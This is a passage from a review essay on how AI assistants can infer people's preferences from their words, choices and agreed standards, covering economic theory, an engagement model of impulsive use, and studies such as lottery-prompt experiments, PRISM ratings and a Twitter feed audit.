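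Even honest choices may not contain enough information. Suppose two colleagues value a Monday meeting at 0.51 and a Tuesday meeting at 0.49, while a third values Tuesday at 1 and Monday at 0. If the assistant sees only which day each person picks, it will choose Monday by two to one, but Monday is worth 1.02 to the group and Tuesday 1.98. To learn more, Fickinger and colleagues propose that the assistant usually carry out a person's choice only if she has not chosen that option before. She then has to pick her next favorite each time, which reveals her full ranking but not how strongly she feels.

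The designers also have to decide what "best for the group" means. Fickinger and colleagues mention two common rules, maximizing the sum of everyone's rewards and maximizing the reward of whoever is worst off. If evening meetings help the manager more than they harm Dana, the assistant may fill her evenings under the first rule but keep them free under the second. Knowing exactly what both of them want would not be enough for the assistant to choose between the rules.

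## The case for considered preferences or agreed standards

Even when an assistant serves only one person, it may not be able to tell what to do from what that person says and chooses. Some critics think it should serve the person's considered preferences, which in their view have authority over both passing remarks and impulses. Others deny that preferences of any kind are the right target, and want the assistant to meet standards that fit its role and that the people it affects have agreed on. Both groups still use words and choices as evidence, but not as the final test of whether the assistant has done well.

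### Informed preferences

The economist John Harsanyi defended considered preferences in "Morality and the theory of rational behaviour", an essay in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982). He distinguished the preferences people show in their behaviour from their true preferences, which are those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in a suitable state of mind for a rational choice.

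Dana could fall short in each of these ways. She might accept an evening call because she does not know the client is free at noon, has lost count of the evenings she has already given up, or is flattered by the invitation. Harsanyi's view implies that she truly prefers the free evening if she would decline the call without these influences, and truly prefers the call if she would still accept it, even if everyone else thinks she works too much.

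Harsanyi held that morality should ignore antisocial preferences, such as those that come from sadism or envy. He needed a separate moral argument for this, because well-informed people can still want to hurt others.

### Discounting suspect choices

Nobody can observe what a perfectly informed Dana would choose. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, work instead with the choices people actually make. They count x as better than y for a person if she never chooses y when x is available. If she sometimes chooses x and sometimes y, the rule leaves the two unranked. Under weak assumptions, the resulting ranking contains no cycles, and it never places an option she chose below one she could have chosen instead.

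Standard economics does not need such a rule because it assumes that choices do not vary with "ancillary conditions", a term from Bernheim and Rangel's *Toward Choice-Theoretic Foundations for Behavioral Welfare Economics*. These are features of a situation, such as the layout of a screen, that may affect a choice but that an analyst treats as irrelevant to what is better for the person.

Suppose Dana gets four similar evening invitations. She opens two at her desk, sees the hour and declines. She opens the other two on her phone, which shows only the title, and accepts. Since she has chosen both ways, the rule gives no ranking. But Bernheim and Rangel allow refinements, in which an analyst discounts choices made under a known distortion. The phone hid the hour, so an analyst could set those two acceptances aside. In the remaining choices she keeps her evening free, so the free evening counts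 as better for her.

This method does not need a theory of what drives Dana's choices. In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Bernheim counts that as an advantage, because assumptions about people's underlying objectives may be impossible to verify. For example, the conclusion about Dana's values reversed depending on whether the calculation included her embarrassment about refusing her manager. But the analyst still needs evidence that something distorted a choice, and the choice alone can't provide it. A log can show what appeared on Dana's phone, but it is much harder to show whether her wish to please her manager distorted her choice or was a good reason for it.

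### A model of impulsive use

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, examine what happens when a system treats impulses as if they were considered preferences. In their example, a party guest eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest wants more, when the guest is hoping someone will move the bowl. The paper models a platform that shows people a stream of items, such as posts or videos, and whose only goal is to make its users happy. Any harm in the model therefore comes from misunderstanding users, not from pursuing profit.

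The model divides a user into two parts. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the current item. System 2 looks ahead, and Kleinberg and colleagues treat its preferences as the user's actual ones. Four numbers describe a session:

- v is the average value of an item to system 2 while it is still interested.
- W is the value of what the user could be doing instead.
- q is the chance, after each item, that system 2 is still interested.
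- p is the chance that an item appeals to system 1, in which case the user moves on to the next item without thinking about leaving.

A session has two phases. While system 2 is interested, the user consumes an average of 1/(1 − q) items and gains v − W from each. After that, further items are worth nothing to system 2, but the user can leave only when an item fails to appeal to system 1. This takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, and she loses W on each because she could be doing something else. Adding the two phases gives

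Expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

System 2 also decides whether to open the app in the first place, and the user stays away if her expected utility is below zero. With v = 1.5 and W = 1, the formulas give these results:

| Content | p | q | Items per session | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Harder to put down | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 1.5 |
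| Much harder to put down | 0.714 | 0.8 | 7.5 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.867 | 7.5 | 3.75 |

The platform sees the average session grow from 5 items to 7.5 whether it makes its content much harder to put down or keeps it interesting for longer. But making the content harder to put down eliminates the user's benefit from the app, while keeping it interesting for longer increases that benefit by 50%.

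If p rises above 0.714, she stops using the app. A platform that increased p in small steps would therefore see engagement rise steadily and then suddenly fall to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p changes, the value of p that maximizes engagement always leaves the user with zero utility.

The platform could tell the two kinds of 7.5-item session apart by looking at the distribution of session lengths as well as the average. Single-item sessions would make up 6% of visits if the content were much harder to put down, and 13% if it were interesting for longer. But this doesn't always work, because swapping p and q in the model changes what keeps the user there without changing the distribution. If v is 4, content with q = 0.8 and p = 0.5 is worth 14 to her, while content with q = 0.5 and p = 0.8 is worth 2, yet sessions average 6 items in both cases. This is another identifiability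 problem, because the platform couldn't tell which kind of content she is getting however many session lengths it recorded.

Making content more tempting can also help the user if it makes the content better. Suppose q stays at 0.8 and v rises from 1.5 towards 2.5 as p rises from 0 towards 1. Her utility peaks at about 4.0, when p is 0.55 and sessions average 6.2 items. A platform that maximized session length would raise p to 0.87, where sessions average almost 12 items and her utility is zero.

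Long sessions can be a bad sign even when nobody acts on impulse. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. With p = 0, raising q from 0.8 to 0.9 while v falls from 1.5 to 1.1 lengthens the session from 5 items to 10 but cuts its value from 2.5 to 1. An assistant that spreads a simple answer over ten messages could have the same effect.

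In another version of the model, the user picks each item from a menu and impulsively takes any option that appeals to system 1. If each option has a 20% chance of appealing, there is a 67% chance that at least one of five will. A longer menu also makes it easier to find something valuable, so adding options can help the user up to a point. However, a platform that chooses the number of options by measuring engagement tends to offer more than is best for the user. An assistant that ends every answer with suggestions for what to ask next might also offer too many.

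A platform can find out what kind of content it has by asking users how much they wanted to consume. In the example, a user whose content is much harder to put down consumes 7.5 items on average but wants only 5, while a user whose content is interesting for longer wants all 7.5. If the first user reports her preference accurately, the platform can work out that p is 0.714. The platform can also insert breaks, which give system 2 a chance to take control. If many users leave at a break, impulse was probably keeping them there. The platform can use a small number of answers or breaks to interpret a much larger record of behaviour.

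The model assumes that considered preferences should take priority, so it cannot show that they should. Its utility formula ignores any pleasure that system 1 gets from an item, and someone who unwinds by watching silly videos might reasonably object. The model also assumes that users know how much good a visit will do them on average and that their tastes do not change. Only field evidence can show how closely real platforms resemble the model.

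### Standards for the assistant's role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider informed preferences only a partial solution. They argue from four main premises that a general assistant should not aim at preferences at all.

1. People's preferences come from their values and reasons. Dana may prefer free evenings because she wants to be there for her daughter. A system that learned only the preference would not know what to do on an evening when her daughter is away.
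2. People cannot always measure their values on one scale. Someone might have to choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither option without finding them equally good. A reward function cannot represent this, because it gives each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or not.
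3. Theories of rational choice do not say which preferences are acceptable. Expected utility theory tells people how to pursue what they want, but not whether they should want it.
4. Some changes in preference have nothing to do with better information. People may practise an art form in order to appreciate it more, or adapt to oppressive surroundings. Their later preferences are no better informed than their earlier ones, so the advice to follow informed preferences does not say which to serve.

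Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that preferences are evidence of what people value and should not be the target. They accept that a single reward function can work for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people usually know how they would trade quality against cost. They argue that a general assistant should instead live up to the ideal of a good assistant.

Such an assistant would not assume that Dana's preferences about work meetings also apply to family dinners. If she were deciding whether to take a job abroad, it would help her understand the options without trying to pick the best one for her. It would respect her values, which can take priority over an immediate request, and it would let those values change without manipulating her. It would also consider other people, so if she were angry with a colleague and asked for help harming him, it might try to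 dissuade her or refuse.

According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, developers already train assistants to meet standards of this kind, although developers describe the training as matching human preferences. Developers typically ask raters whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than whether they would want it for themselves. On this account, a rating measures how well an answer meets a standard more than what the rater wants.

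Assistants affect people who do not use them, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake to negotiate the standards. Negotiation can give a different result from adding up preferences. In their example, most users say they would enjoy a language model that can generate copyrighted short stories. Adding up preferences would favour such a model, but a fair agreement might give copyright holders a veto. Similarly, developers who collect judgments about harmful language might give more weight to the people it would harm, who also tend to know more about its effects. Dana and her manager might agree on a limit of two evening meetings a week without first agreeing on how to weigh her rest against the manager's project.

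### Preferences that people form when asked

People may not have a settled preference until someone asks, so there may be no hidden objective to find. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites research by the psychologist Paul Slovic and others suggesting that people often construct their preferences on the spot. Their answers can depend on whether they have to choose between options, rate them or price them. In an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people favoured a medical treatment more when they read its survival rate than when they read its death rate, although the probabilities were identical.

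A question can therefore change the preference the assistant is trying to measure. The assistant could ask Dana whether she wants to protect her evenings with her family, or whether she wants to be available when a client needs her. She might say yes to either question and mean it. Choosing questions by expected information gain does not solve this, because the calculation assumes that her answer depends on a θ that existed before the question.

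Making a choice can have a similar effect. Kanwal and Tran cite research finding that people often come to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their original preference was weak or uncertain. Dana may have accepted the third meeting partly because she had accepted the first two.

Kanwal and Tran argue that developers should therefore limit how an assistant changes people's preferences over time. In their formal sketch, θ can change at every step:

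(xₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁, bₜ₊₁) ~ P(· | xₜ, θₜ, bₜ, aₜ, mₜ)

Here x is the state of the world, b is what the person believes about it, a is what the assistant does, and m is how it presents information or asks questions. The formula says that all of these, along with her current preferences, can affect what she wants next. They propose five requirements:

- Inner coherence: the assistant should not create lasting conflict between a person's immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values.
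- Reflective endorsement: when she looks back at the end of a period, she should broadly approve of how it went.
- Bounded influence: the assistant should not change her preferences too much or too quickly.
- Epistemic integrity: it should not add to the factual errors on which her preferences depend.
- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less sure it is of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

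To check for bounded influence, designers would compare a person's expected preferences with the preferences that person would have had under some baseline, and add up the differences over time. Suppose Dana would keep giving rest a weight of 0.6 if the assistant only passed on her invitations. If the assistant promotes evening meetings, the expected weight falls to 0.55 after one month, 0.50 after two and 0.45 after three. The differences of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 add up to 0.30, so this assistant would exceed a limit of 0.25.

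In practice, nobody can observe these weights directly, and the result depends on the baseline. Kanwal and Tran admit that comparing an assistant against no intervention is not enough when someone's existing preferences reflect an addiction, because that person may need an assistant that influences them. They also don't specify how large each limit should be, and they report no experiments.

Harsanyi's view also faces a problem if people construct their preferences. A week of calm reflection might create Dana's opinion of evening work instead of uncovering it, and she might have reached a different opinion if she had considered the same facts in another order. Agreed standards depend less on finding an existing preference, although the framing of a proposal can also influence the people negotiating them.

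### Paternalism

An assistant that can set aside both what Dana says and what she does might impose its developer's idea of a good life on her. Bernheim and Rangel's basic rule never overrules a choice, but only because it gives no ranking when her choices conflict, which is when the assistant most needs guidance. Refinements that do produce a ranking set some of her choices aside.

Harsanyi would reply that a person's true preferences are still her own. This is reassuring only if the assistant estimates them correctly. Kleinberg and colleagues recommend a less restrictive approach. In their example, a sensible host would refill the salad bowl automatically and be more careful with the chips, without banning them. Breaks in a feed are also fairly respectful of the user, because she decides whether to continue.

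Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a good assistant respects a person's autonomy, so they want it to leave hard choices to her. But they also allow her values to take priority over her immediate requests. They do not claim to have a definitive list of standards and think society will have to settle the standards, so it remains unclear how often an assistant could refuse Dana something for her own sake.

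### Access to an idealised self

Even a developer who doesn't want to impose anything could be wrong about what Dana would want if she knew more and thought harder. Such a mistake is hard to detect, because the assistant can always attribute Dana's objections to ignorance or haste.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling people as making sensible use of limited time and attention. An assistant could then make allowances for failed plans and give more weight to decisions people took longer over. If Dana wrote her instruction on a quiet Sunday and accepted the meetings between two calls, the assistant would give more weight to the instruction. This proposal is more practical than imagining what a perfectly informed Dana would want, because an assistant may be able to observe how long she took. But people can spend a long time talking themselves into a bad decision.

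The assistant could also wait and see whether Dana approves later, as reflective endorsement requires. But it could pass this test by changing her. After a year of evening meetings, she might come to like them. Kanwal and Tran's limit on influence would help rule this out, but it brings back the problem of measuring how much her preferences have changed.

### Who sets the standards

Agreed standards do not require anyone to know what an idealised Dana would want, but somebody has to decide who negotiates them and what happens if negotiations fail. Companies that build assistants have commercial interests and far more control over the product than Dana or her colleagues do.

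Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that an assistant could follow standards that people would agree on, even if they have not done so. When a system has little effect on anyone else, people who disagree can each use their own. Disagreement is more dangerous when one person's system harms others, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope the parties would then negotiate at least minimal safety standards. They also expect people to agree on principles more easily than on a way to compare everyone's preferences.

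Principles are plausibly easier to agree on, since people with very different ideas of a good life often accept the same rules against lying and violence. The appeal to hypothetical agreement is weaker, because developers can't observe what people would agree to under fair conditions any more than they can observe what Dana would want after ideal reflection. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that technical advances will not be enough, and call for democratic bodies with legitimate authority over AI systems. Without such bodies, developers can claim that people would accept their standards, but the people affected have no reliable way to challenge them.

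## Can people say what they want?

Anyone who negotiates an assistant's standards or writes it an instruction has to put what they want into words. They may know what they want but leave part of it out, or they may be wrong about what matters to them. Better questions could draw out what they omitted, but people who have misjudged what matters to them will give a mistaken answer even to a very good question.

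### Research on self-insight

Psychologists have long doubted that people understand their own judgments. Chen and Zheng summarise Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's influential 1977 argument that people have limited access to the causes of their judgments. When asked for a reason, people often give a plausible theory of what should have mattered. The theory may be correct, but it can also miss a less obvious influence. Dana might say she accepted a call because the client is important, when she would have accepted any call that came in just before lunch. In 2005, Johansson and colleagues found that people can even give reasons for choices they did not make.

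Other psychologists compare how much people say different considerations matter to them with how much those considerations affect their judgments. For instance, a researcher could ask a manager to judge many job applicants, calculate how much experience and test scores affected the judgments, and then ask the manager how much each counted. Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein in 1971, and Reilly and Doherty in 1992, concluded that what people report only partly matches what researchers calculate from their judgments.

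What people say they value can fail to match their choices even when they understand their own values. They may judge inconsistently, or the researcher may have measured something other than what they meant. If a manager says he values "experience" and means work on difficult projects, a researcher who counts years of employment will wrongly conclude that he doesn't know what he values.

### Describing a taste for risk

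In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, the economists Keaton Ellis and Wanying Huang tested how well people can describe their preferences to an AI when money depends on it. They asked 267 American adults to make 13 choices, each between two lotteries. Some choices were easy because one lottery was plainly better or paid far more on average. Others were hard, or tested for patterns that standard economic theory rules out.

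Participants then wrote a prompt telling an AI agent how to choose for them, and could look back at their earlier choices while they wrote. Finally, they chose between 13 new pairs of similar lotteries, without knowing that the researchers would compare these new choices with an AI's predictions. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5, a leading language model at the time.

| What the prediction used | New choices predicted correctly |
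|---|---|
| No information about the person | 65% |
| The person's own prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that Claude wrote from the person's 13 choices | 73% |
| The 13 choices themselves | 74% |
| A standard economic model fitted to the 13 choices | 75% |

The economic model estimates each person's attitude to risk and uses the logistic choice rule to allow for errors. It did about as well as the agent that saw the choices, so Claude probably missed little that a standard method would have found.

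Agents did better with people's choices than with their prompts. The difference is statistically clear but small, at three percentage points, or 0.4 of a choice over 13 lotteries. An agent with no information got 65% right. Prompts added 6 points and choices added 9, so people's words helped about two thirds as much as their choices did.

But choices were also an efficient way to communicate. Two choices could match the accuracy of the average prompt if they came from the hard pairs or the pairs that tested economic theory. Two easy choices raised accuracy only to 68%, probably because nearly everyone answers easy questions the same way.

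The averages also hide large differences between people. Choices worked better for 46% of participants, prompts worked better for 28%, and the rest did equally well with both.

### Why the trouble lies in articulation

Three things could explain why people's prompts did worse than their choices. Claude might be bad at following written instructions, words might be unable to convey a taste for risk, or people might leave out things that words could convey. Ellis and Huang also had Claude write prompts, giving it the same instructions as the participants, and these prompts worked about as well as the choices themselves. Claude could therefore follow written instructions, and words could convey nearly everything useful in the choices, but the participants had left some of it out.

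People's prompts averaged 239 characters, while Claude's averaged 1,546. People used words such as "highest" and "chance" five times as often as Claude did, and Claude used "expected" and "value" seven times as often as they did. Someone who writes "go for the highest prize unless the chance is too low" has described a real preference, but the agent still has to guess what counts as too low.

Writing a good prompt was hard for another AI too. When Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with GPT-5.4, the prompts it wrote led to 71% accuracy, no better than the prompts people wrote themselves. With Claude's prompts, GPT-5.4 reached 74%.

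The experiment traces the problem to what people wrote, but it can't show why they wrote it. Some participants may have understood their taste for risk but lacked the words to describe it. Others may have been wrong about how they made their choices, as Nisbett and Wilson would predict. Still others may have stopped writing once the required minute was over. Ellis and Huang also report that the two agents' accuracy differed less when a participant's prompt resembled Claude's, but this resemblance accounted for only about 1% of the variation between people.

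Prompts worked worst for people whose choices were hardest to describe with a simple rule. Suppose someone prefers a guaranteed $30 to an 80% chance of $40. Dividing both probabilities by four gives a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $40, and many people switch to the chance of $40. Expected utility theory, the standard economic account of choice under risk, rules out this switch, because dividing both probabilities by the same number should not change which option is better.

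The experiment gave participants four opportunities to show this pattern or a related one. For those who never did, prompts and choices worked about equally well. For each additional instance, the agent that used the prompt was 4.1 points less accurate, while the agent that used the choices was only 2.6 points less accurate. Ellis and Huang suggest that participants who showed these patterns more often have more complicated preferences, which their choices reflect without them having to describe each part.

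Participants also decided whether an agent should act for them based on their prompt or their choices. Leaving out ties, 56% picked the more accurate agent, which is not significantly better than chance. 82% picked the agent they expected to be at least as accurate as the other, so most were trying to pick the better one. Those who picked the agent based on their prompt thought it was more accurate, but on average the one based on their choices was. Users may therefore not know which method works better when an assistant lets them decide how it learns from them.

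### Abstract priorities and AI answers

An AI's answers differ in many more ways than lotteries, which differ only in their prizes and probabilities, and people usually describe the answers they want in general terms such as "accurate" or "creative". For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected both general statements of what people want and ratings of specific answers from 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Participants first rated how important various attributes were to them in an AI's responses. They then wrote prompts on subjects of their choice, received answers from up to four language models at a time, and rated each answer on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Kirk and colleagues call the ratings of answers "contextual" rather than "revealed" preferences because economists use "revealed preference" for assumptions that let them infer preferences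 from choices.

The survey answers did not distinguish participants very well. Nearly everyone thought that factual, fluent and helpful responses were important, and these attributes averaged between 86 and 89 out of 100. People disagreed much more about whether an AI should reflect their own values, and the average score for this was 54.

Chen and Zheng used the PRISM data to test whether people's stated priorities matched their ratings. For each of seven attributes, they chose a feature of the text that a computer could measure. They counted numbers and capitalised words as a sign of factual content, for example, and cautionary phrases as a sign of safety. Slightly simplified, their model of a rating is

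rating = average for that prompt + Σ (wₖ + gₖ·Sₖ)·xₖ

Here xₖ is how much of feature k an answer has compared with the other answers to the same prompt, and wₖ is the weight an average participant gives that feature. Sₖ is how important the participant said the matching attribute was, relative to the other six. If people reward what they say matters to them, a higher stated priority should go with a larger weight, so gₖ should be positive.

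The average of the seven gₖ was 0.09, with a standard error of 0.08, so the true average could easily be zero. The clearest exception was helpfulness. Participants who rated it more important also gave somewhat more weight to how closely an answer matched their prompt.

Chen and Zheng also measured features that the survey had not covered. One of these, length, had the largest weight of all.

| Feature of the answer | Matching survey attribute | Rating points per standard deviation |
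|---|---|---|
| Length | None | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the prompt | Helpfulness | +3.69 |
| Refusals and AI disclaimers | None | −2.14 |
| Lists and headings | None | +1.93 |
| Coherence | Being well written | +1.58 |
| Cautionary phrases | Safety | +0.05 |

Length mattered even though Kirk and colleagues had told the models to keep their answers to about 50 words. Nobody varied length alone, so some of its apparent effect may come from other qualities that longer answers tend to have.

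### What people mean by "factual"

These results could mean that people do not know what they reward, or that the text features are poor measures of the attributes people had in mind. Participants found longer answers more factual, but they did not find answers with more numbers and capitalised words noticeably more factual. Someone who says she cares about facts may therefore reward every answer that seems factual to her without rewarding the feature researchers counted.

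To test this explanation, Chen and Zheng replaced the text features with other people's impressions. After each conversation, participants had judged how well their favourite answer did on each attribute. The researchers used the judgments of half the participants to build a profile of each language model, then tested whether the other half's stated priorities predicted how they rated those models.

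Participants who placed a higher priority on an attribute gave higher ratings to models that others considered strong on it. The average gₖ was 0.93, compared with 0.08 for text features in the same comparison. When the researchers matched each priority with the profile for a different attribute, the average fell to −0.06, so the result does not just reflect a tendency to like models that are good at everything. After they removed each model's general reputation from its profile, the average was 0.29, still clearly above zero.

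This is evidence of self-insight, though the profiles are an imprecise measure. Each profile describes a model's favoured answers on average, not the particular answer a participant was rating. People also tended to consider models that were strong on one attribute strong on the others.

People's explanations for individual choices followed a similar pattern. Participants who said they had chosen an answer because it was factual usually also said that it seemed factual, but their explanations were only weakly related to the answer's measured features, including length. This partly fits Nisbett and Wilson's argument, since people could report their impression of an answer but were much less informative about which features of the text might have produced it.

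Dana may be right that she wants "efficient" meetings, but an assistant still has to find out whether a meeting seems efficient to her when it is short, has an agenda or ends with a decision.

### Specific requests

People were more informative when they commented on specific features. After each conversation, PRISM participants could write what they would change, and about 7% asked at least once for shorter answers and 24% for longer ones. Chen and Zheng found that participants who asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight. The result held when the researchers used only earlier conversations, so the requests were not just reactions to the answers under study. Participants' stated priorities among the seven attributes did not detectably predict the weight they gave length.

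By one estimate, someone who asks for shorter answers in a quarter of her conversations gives length a weight about 1.5 points lower than someone who never mentions it. If the second person has the average weight of 5.6, the first still rates answers about 4 points higher for each extra standard deviation of length. Her requests help predict how she differs from other people, but taking them literally would predict her ratings badly.

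The researchers used simple rules to find these requests, and the rules missed around four in five of them, especially indirect ones such as a wish for more examples. About a quarter of those they did find were not really requests for a change in length. The estimate is therefore uncertain, but like the lottery experiment, it suggests that people's words are most useful when they refer to the details that distinguish one option from another. For the next invitation, a rule such as "nothing after six" is more useful to Dana's assistant than "I value my family time".

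### Predicting the next rating

A profile should help an assistant choose between answers that a user has not yet seen. Chen and Zheng tested this by predicting which of two answers a participant would rate higher. A model that used only the general tastes of all participants was right for 65.8% of pairs.

| Information added to the general model | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
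| Stated priorities, matched to text features | −0.23 |
| Stated priorities, matched to model profiles | +0.02 |
| Demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 |
| Weights learned from the person's other ratings | −0.02 |
| Specific feedback from other conversations | +0.13 |
| Which models the person had liked before | +0.13 |
| No personal information, but a better general model | +1.11 |

A gain of 0.13 points means one more correct prediction in about 770 pairs. Even this gain is uncertain, because it was the largest result among a dozen comparisons. Chen and Zheng note that *PRISM-X* (2026) also found only marginal gains from training models on individuals' own preferences.

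A person's own ratings did not help either, so these results count against choices as much as words. Participants differed in how much they liked long answers, and these differences seemed to last across conversations. But about six conversations per person were too few to measure them accurately. When the researchers estimated each person's weights separately from two halves of their conversations, the two estimates were almost unrelated. Their simulations showed that this would happen with so little data even if everyone had stable tastes.

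An assistant that has known someone for months might learn more, but it should not assume that a short history describes her better than the tastes of people in general do.

### Tastes in fiction

Choices become much more useful when each person makes more of them. In *LiteraryTaste*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people about their reading habits and then had each choose between 100 pairs of short passages, mostly from novels, stories and poems. A small language model trained on 90 of a reader's choices predicted 75.8% of the remaining ones, and training on only 15 choices gave around 70%. The best method using survey answers and demographics reached about 62% for the same readers, compared with 50% for guessing.

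The 75.8% is probably a little too high, because Chung and colleagues kept whichever version of each trained model did best on the test choices. The methods also differed in both the information they used and how they processed it, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either. The results for o4-mini, a language model that the researchers prompted instead of training, allow a more even comparison. It reached 61% both with a reader's survey answers and with a profile that another language model had written from 90 of the reader's choices. With five of the choices as examples, it reached only about 56%. The advantage of choices therefore depended on having enough of them and on training a model directly on them.

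In the lottery experiment, Claude could put 13 choices into words and lose almost no information. Here, a written profile lost most of what the trained model had learned from the same choices. The models that wrote and read the profiles date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones might do better. Literary taste may also be harder to describe than a taste for risk.

In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how much of people's shared taste can be put into words. They collected 317 million judgments of 2.8 million texts, including votes on stories, prizes for papers and decisions to accept computer code. They compared a model trained directly on the texts and judgments with one given only each text's scores on criteria that someone could write down. They used several algorithms to search for these criteria and estimated how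 much any undiscovered ones might add.

Criteria written with a machine's help captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, but only 61–85% in humour, creative writing and peer review. Spangher and colleagues do not claim to have proved that the rest is knowledge people cannot express. They studied the combined judgments of many people, and the share the criteria missed tended to grow as more people took part, so their figures do not show how much of one person's taste could be put into words.

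### Influences people do not notice

People can also be wrong about which information affected them. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 Americans to imagine buying four products for a friend, including a camera and a dog leash. Participants read a description, then an AI-written summary of customer reviews and a few of the reviews, in either order. They rated the product after each step, so the researchers could measure how much each source changed their opinion. At the end, participants ranked the sources by how helpful they were.

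Participants ranked the AI summary as more influential than the reviews in 15.6% of cases, but it actually had more influence in 27–28%. They ranked the two sources correctly in about two thirds of cases, and when they were wrong, they nearly always overestimated the influence of the reviews. Some may have judged what had affected them by relying on a general belief that human reviews are more trustworthy. One participant who wrote "I listen to people over AI" apparently did this.

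However, a source can be helpful without changing anyone's opinion. Someone who already likes a camera may be glad to read four reviews that agree, yet give it the same rating as before. Summaries also had much more influence when participants saw them first. Wang and colleagues had not planned to compare rankings with influence, and participants spent no money of their own. The results are therefore only suggestive evidence that people misjudge what influences them.

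### Later choices as the yardstick

Most of these studies judge people's words by how well the words predict later choices or ratings. That gives choices an advantage, because earlier choices reflect the same habits, moods and mistakes as later ones.

Suppose a lottery participant wants the higher average payout every time and writes "always pick the higher average payout". She misreads small probabilities, so she picks the lower payout in 3 of the first 13 pairs and in 3 similar pairs among the 13 later ones. An agent that follows her instruction matches 10 of her 13 later choices, or 77%, while an agent that copies her mistakes matches all 13. The second agent gets a perfect score on the researchers' measure of understanding, but the first does what she asked and would earn her more money.

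Choices had the greatest advantage over prompts for people who broke the rules of expected utility theory. Ellis and Huang suggest that such people have complicated preferences that are hard to describe. But these people might instead have simple preferences and make predictable mistakes, which an agent could learn from their choices but would not find in their prompts. Match rates alone cannot distinguish these explanations. Ellis and Huang also acknowledge that a person's true preferences may be unclear when temptation or a wish to look good makes their words and choices differ.

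The easy lotteries partly avoid the problem, because one option was plainly better or paid far more on average. In these lotteries, the agent that used choices matched 99% of participants' decisions, and the agent that used prompts matched 95%. Many participants are unlikely to have made the same mistake in such simple cases, so some of the prompts were misleading. The gap was similar for the other lotteries, at 3 to 4 points. Most participants also preferred the agent that they expected to predict their choices better, which supports the researchers' measure.

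Ellis and Huang deliberately made the new lotteries similar to the old ones, which also favoured choices because past choices were directly relevant. Words have a greater advantage when an assistant faces something new. If the same participants had asked an agent to choose their health insurance, a sentence about which medical bills they could not afford might have been more useful than 13 choices between small lotteries.

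### Ratings and decisions in ordinary life

Like the comparisons that train reward models, the choices in these studies had few lasting consequences. The lottery participants earned $12 on average, and the PRISM participants did not have to act on the answers they rated. Someone who rates a long answer highly might prefer a short one if she had to follow the advice within ten minutes.

People may also have been thinking about different things when they described their preferences and when they chose. Chung and colleagues asked readers how much they cared about rich characters and gripping plots, then had them choose between 150-word passages, which have little room for either. A reader who loves long family sagas could answer the survey truthfully and still choose passages for their imagery. Her survey answers might be better at predicting which novels she finishes than which passages she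 picks, but the study did not track which novels anyone finished.

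## Do choices show what people value?

The readers who chose between literary passages were doing a task for researchers, but people on social media click, watch and reply for their own reasons many times a day. If choices show what people value, records of this activity should show it well.

### Ranking by engagement on Twitter

In April 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would retweet a post, reply to it or linger on it for at least two minutes. Milli, Carroll and colleagues audited the ranking in February 2023 with 806 American users, and reported the results in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). A browser extension recorded the first ten posts the algorithm selected for each user while hiding them from view. The researchers also collected the ten most recent posts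 from accounts the user followed. They then showed the user all the posts in random order and asked, for each one, what emotions its author expressed, how it made the user feel, and whether the user wanted to see posts like it.

The chronological feed is a useful comparison because it also reflects whom people choose to follow. Someone who follows angry people will see anger in both feeds, so any difference between the feeds comes from the algorithm. The differences below are in standard deviations (SD), which measure how much posts in the chronological feed vary.

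| Measure | Engagement feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 SD |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 SD |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 SD |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 SD |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 SD |
| Reader's wish to see such posts, all posts | +0.06 SD |
| Reader's wish to see such posts, political posts only | −0.18 SD |

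Experiments inside Twitter had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement feed than with the chronological one. A developer who judged the feeds by time spent would conclude that people preferred the algorithm's choices. When Milli and colleagues asked users, they valued the posts the algorithm chose only slightly more on average, so engagement was still some evidence of what they valued. It was most misleading about politics, where users liked the algorithm's choices less than the political posts in the chronological feed, and the posts it chose were also much angrier (+0.75 SD).

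### Ranking by what users say they want

Milli and colleagues built a third feed for each user from the roughly 20 posts that user had judged. A post scored 1 if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user didn't want more like it. The ten highest-scoring posts made up the feed. It contained less anger, sadness, anxiety and partisan content than the engagement feed, and more happiness.

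However, the feed became less partisan almost entirely by leaving out posts from the other political side. Posts attacking the user's own side became rarer, while posts attacking the other side stayed about as common. After reading, users' opinions of the two sides did not differ significantly between this feed and the engagement feed.

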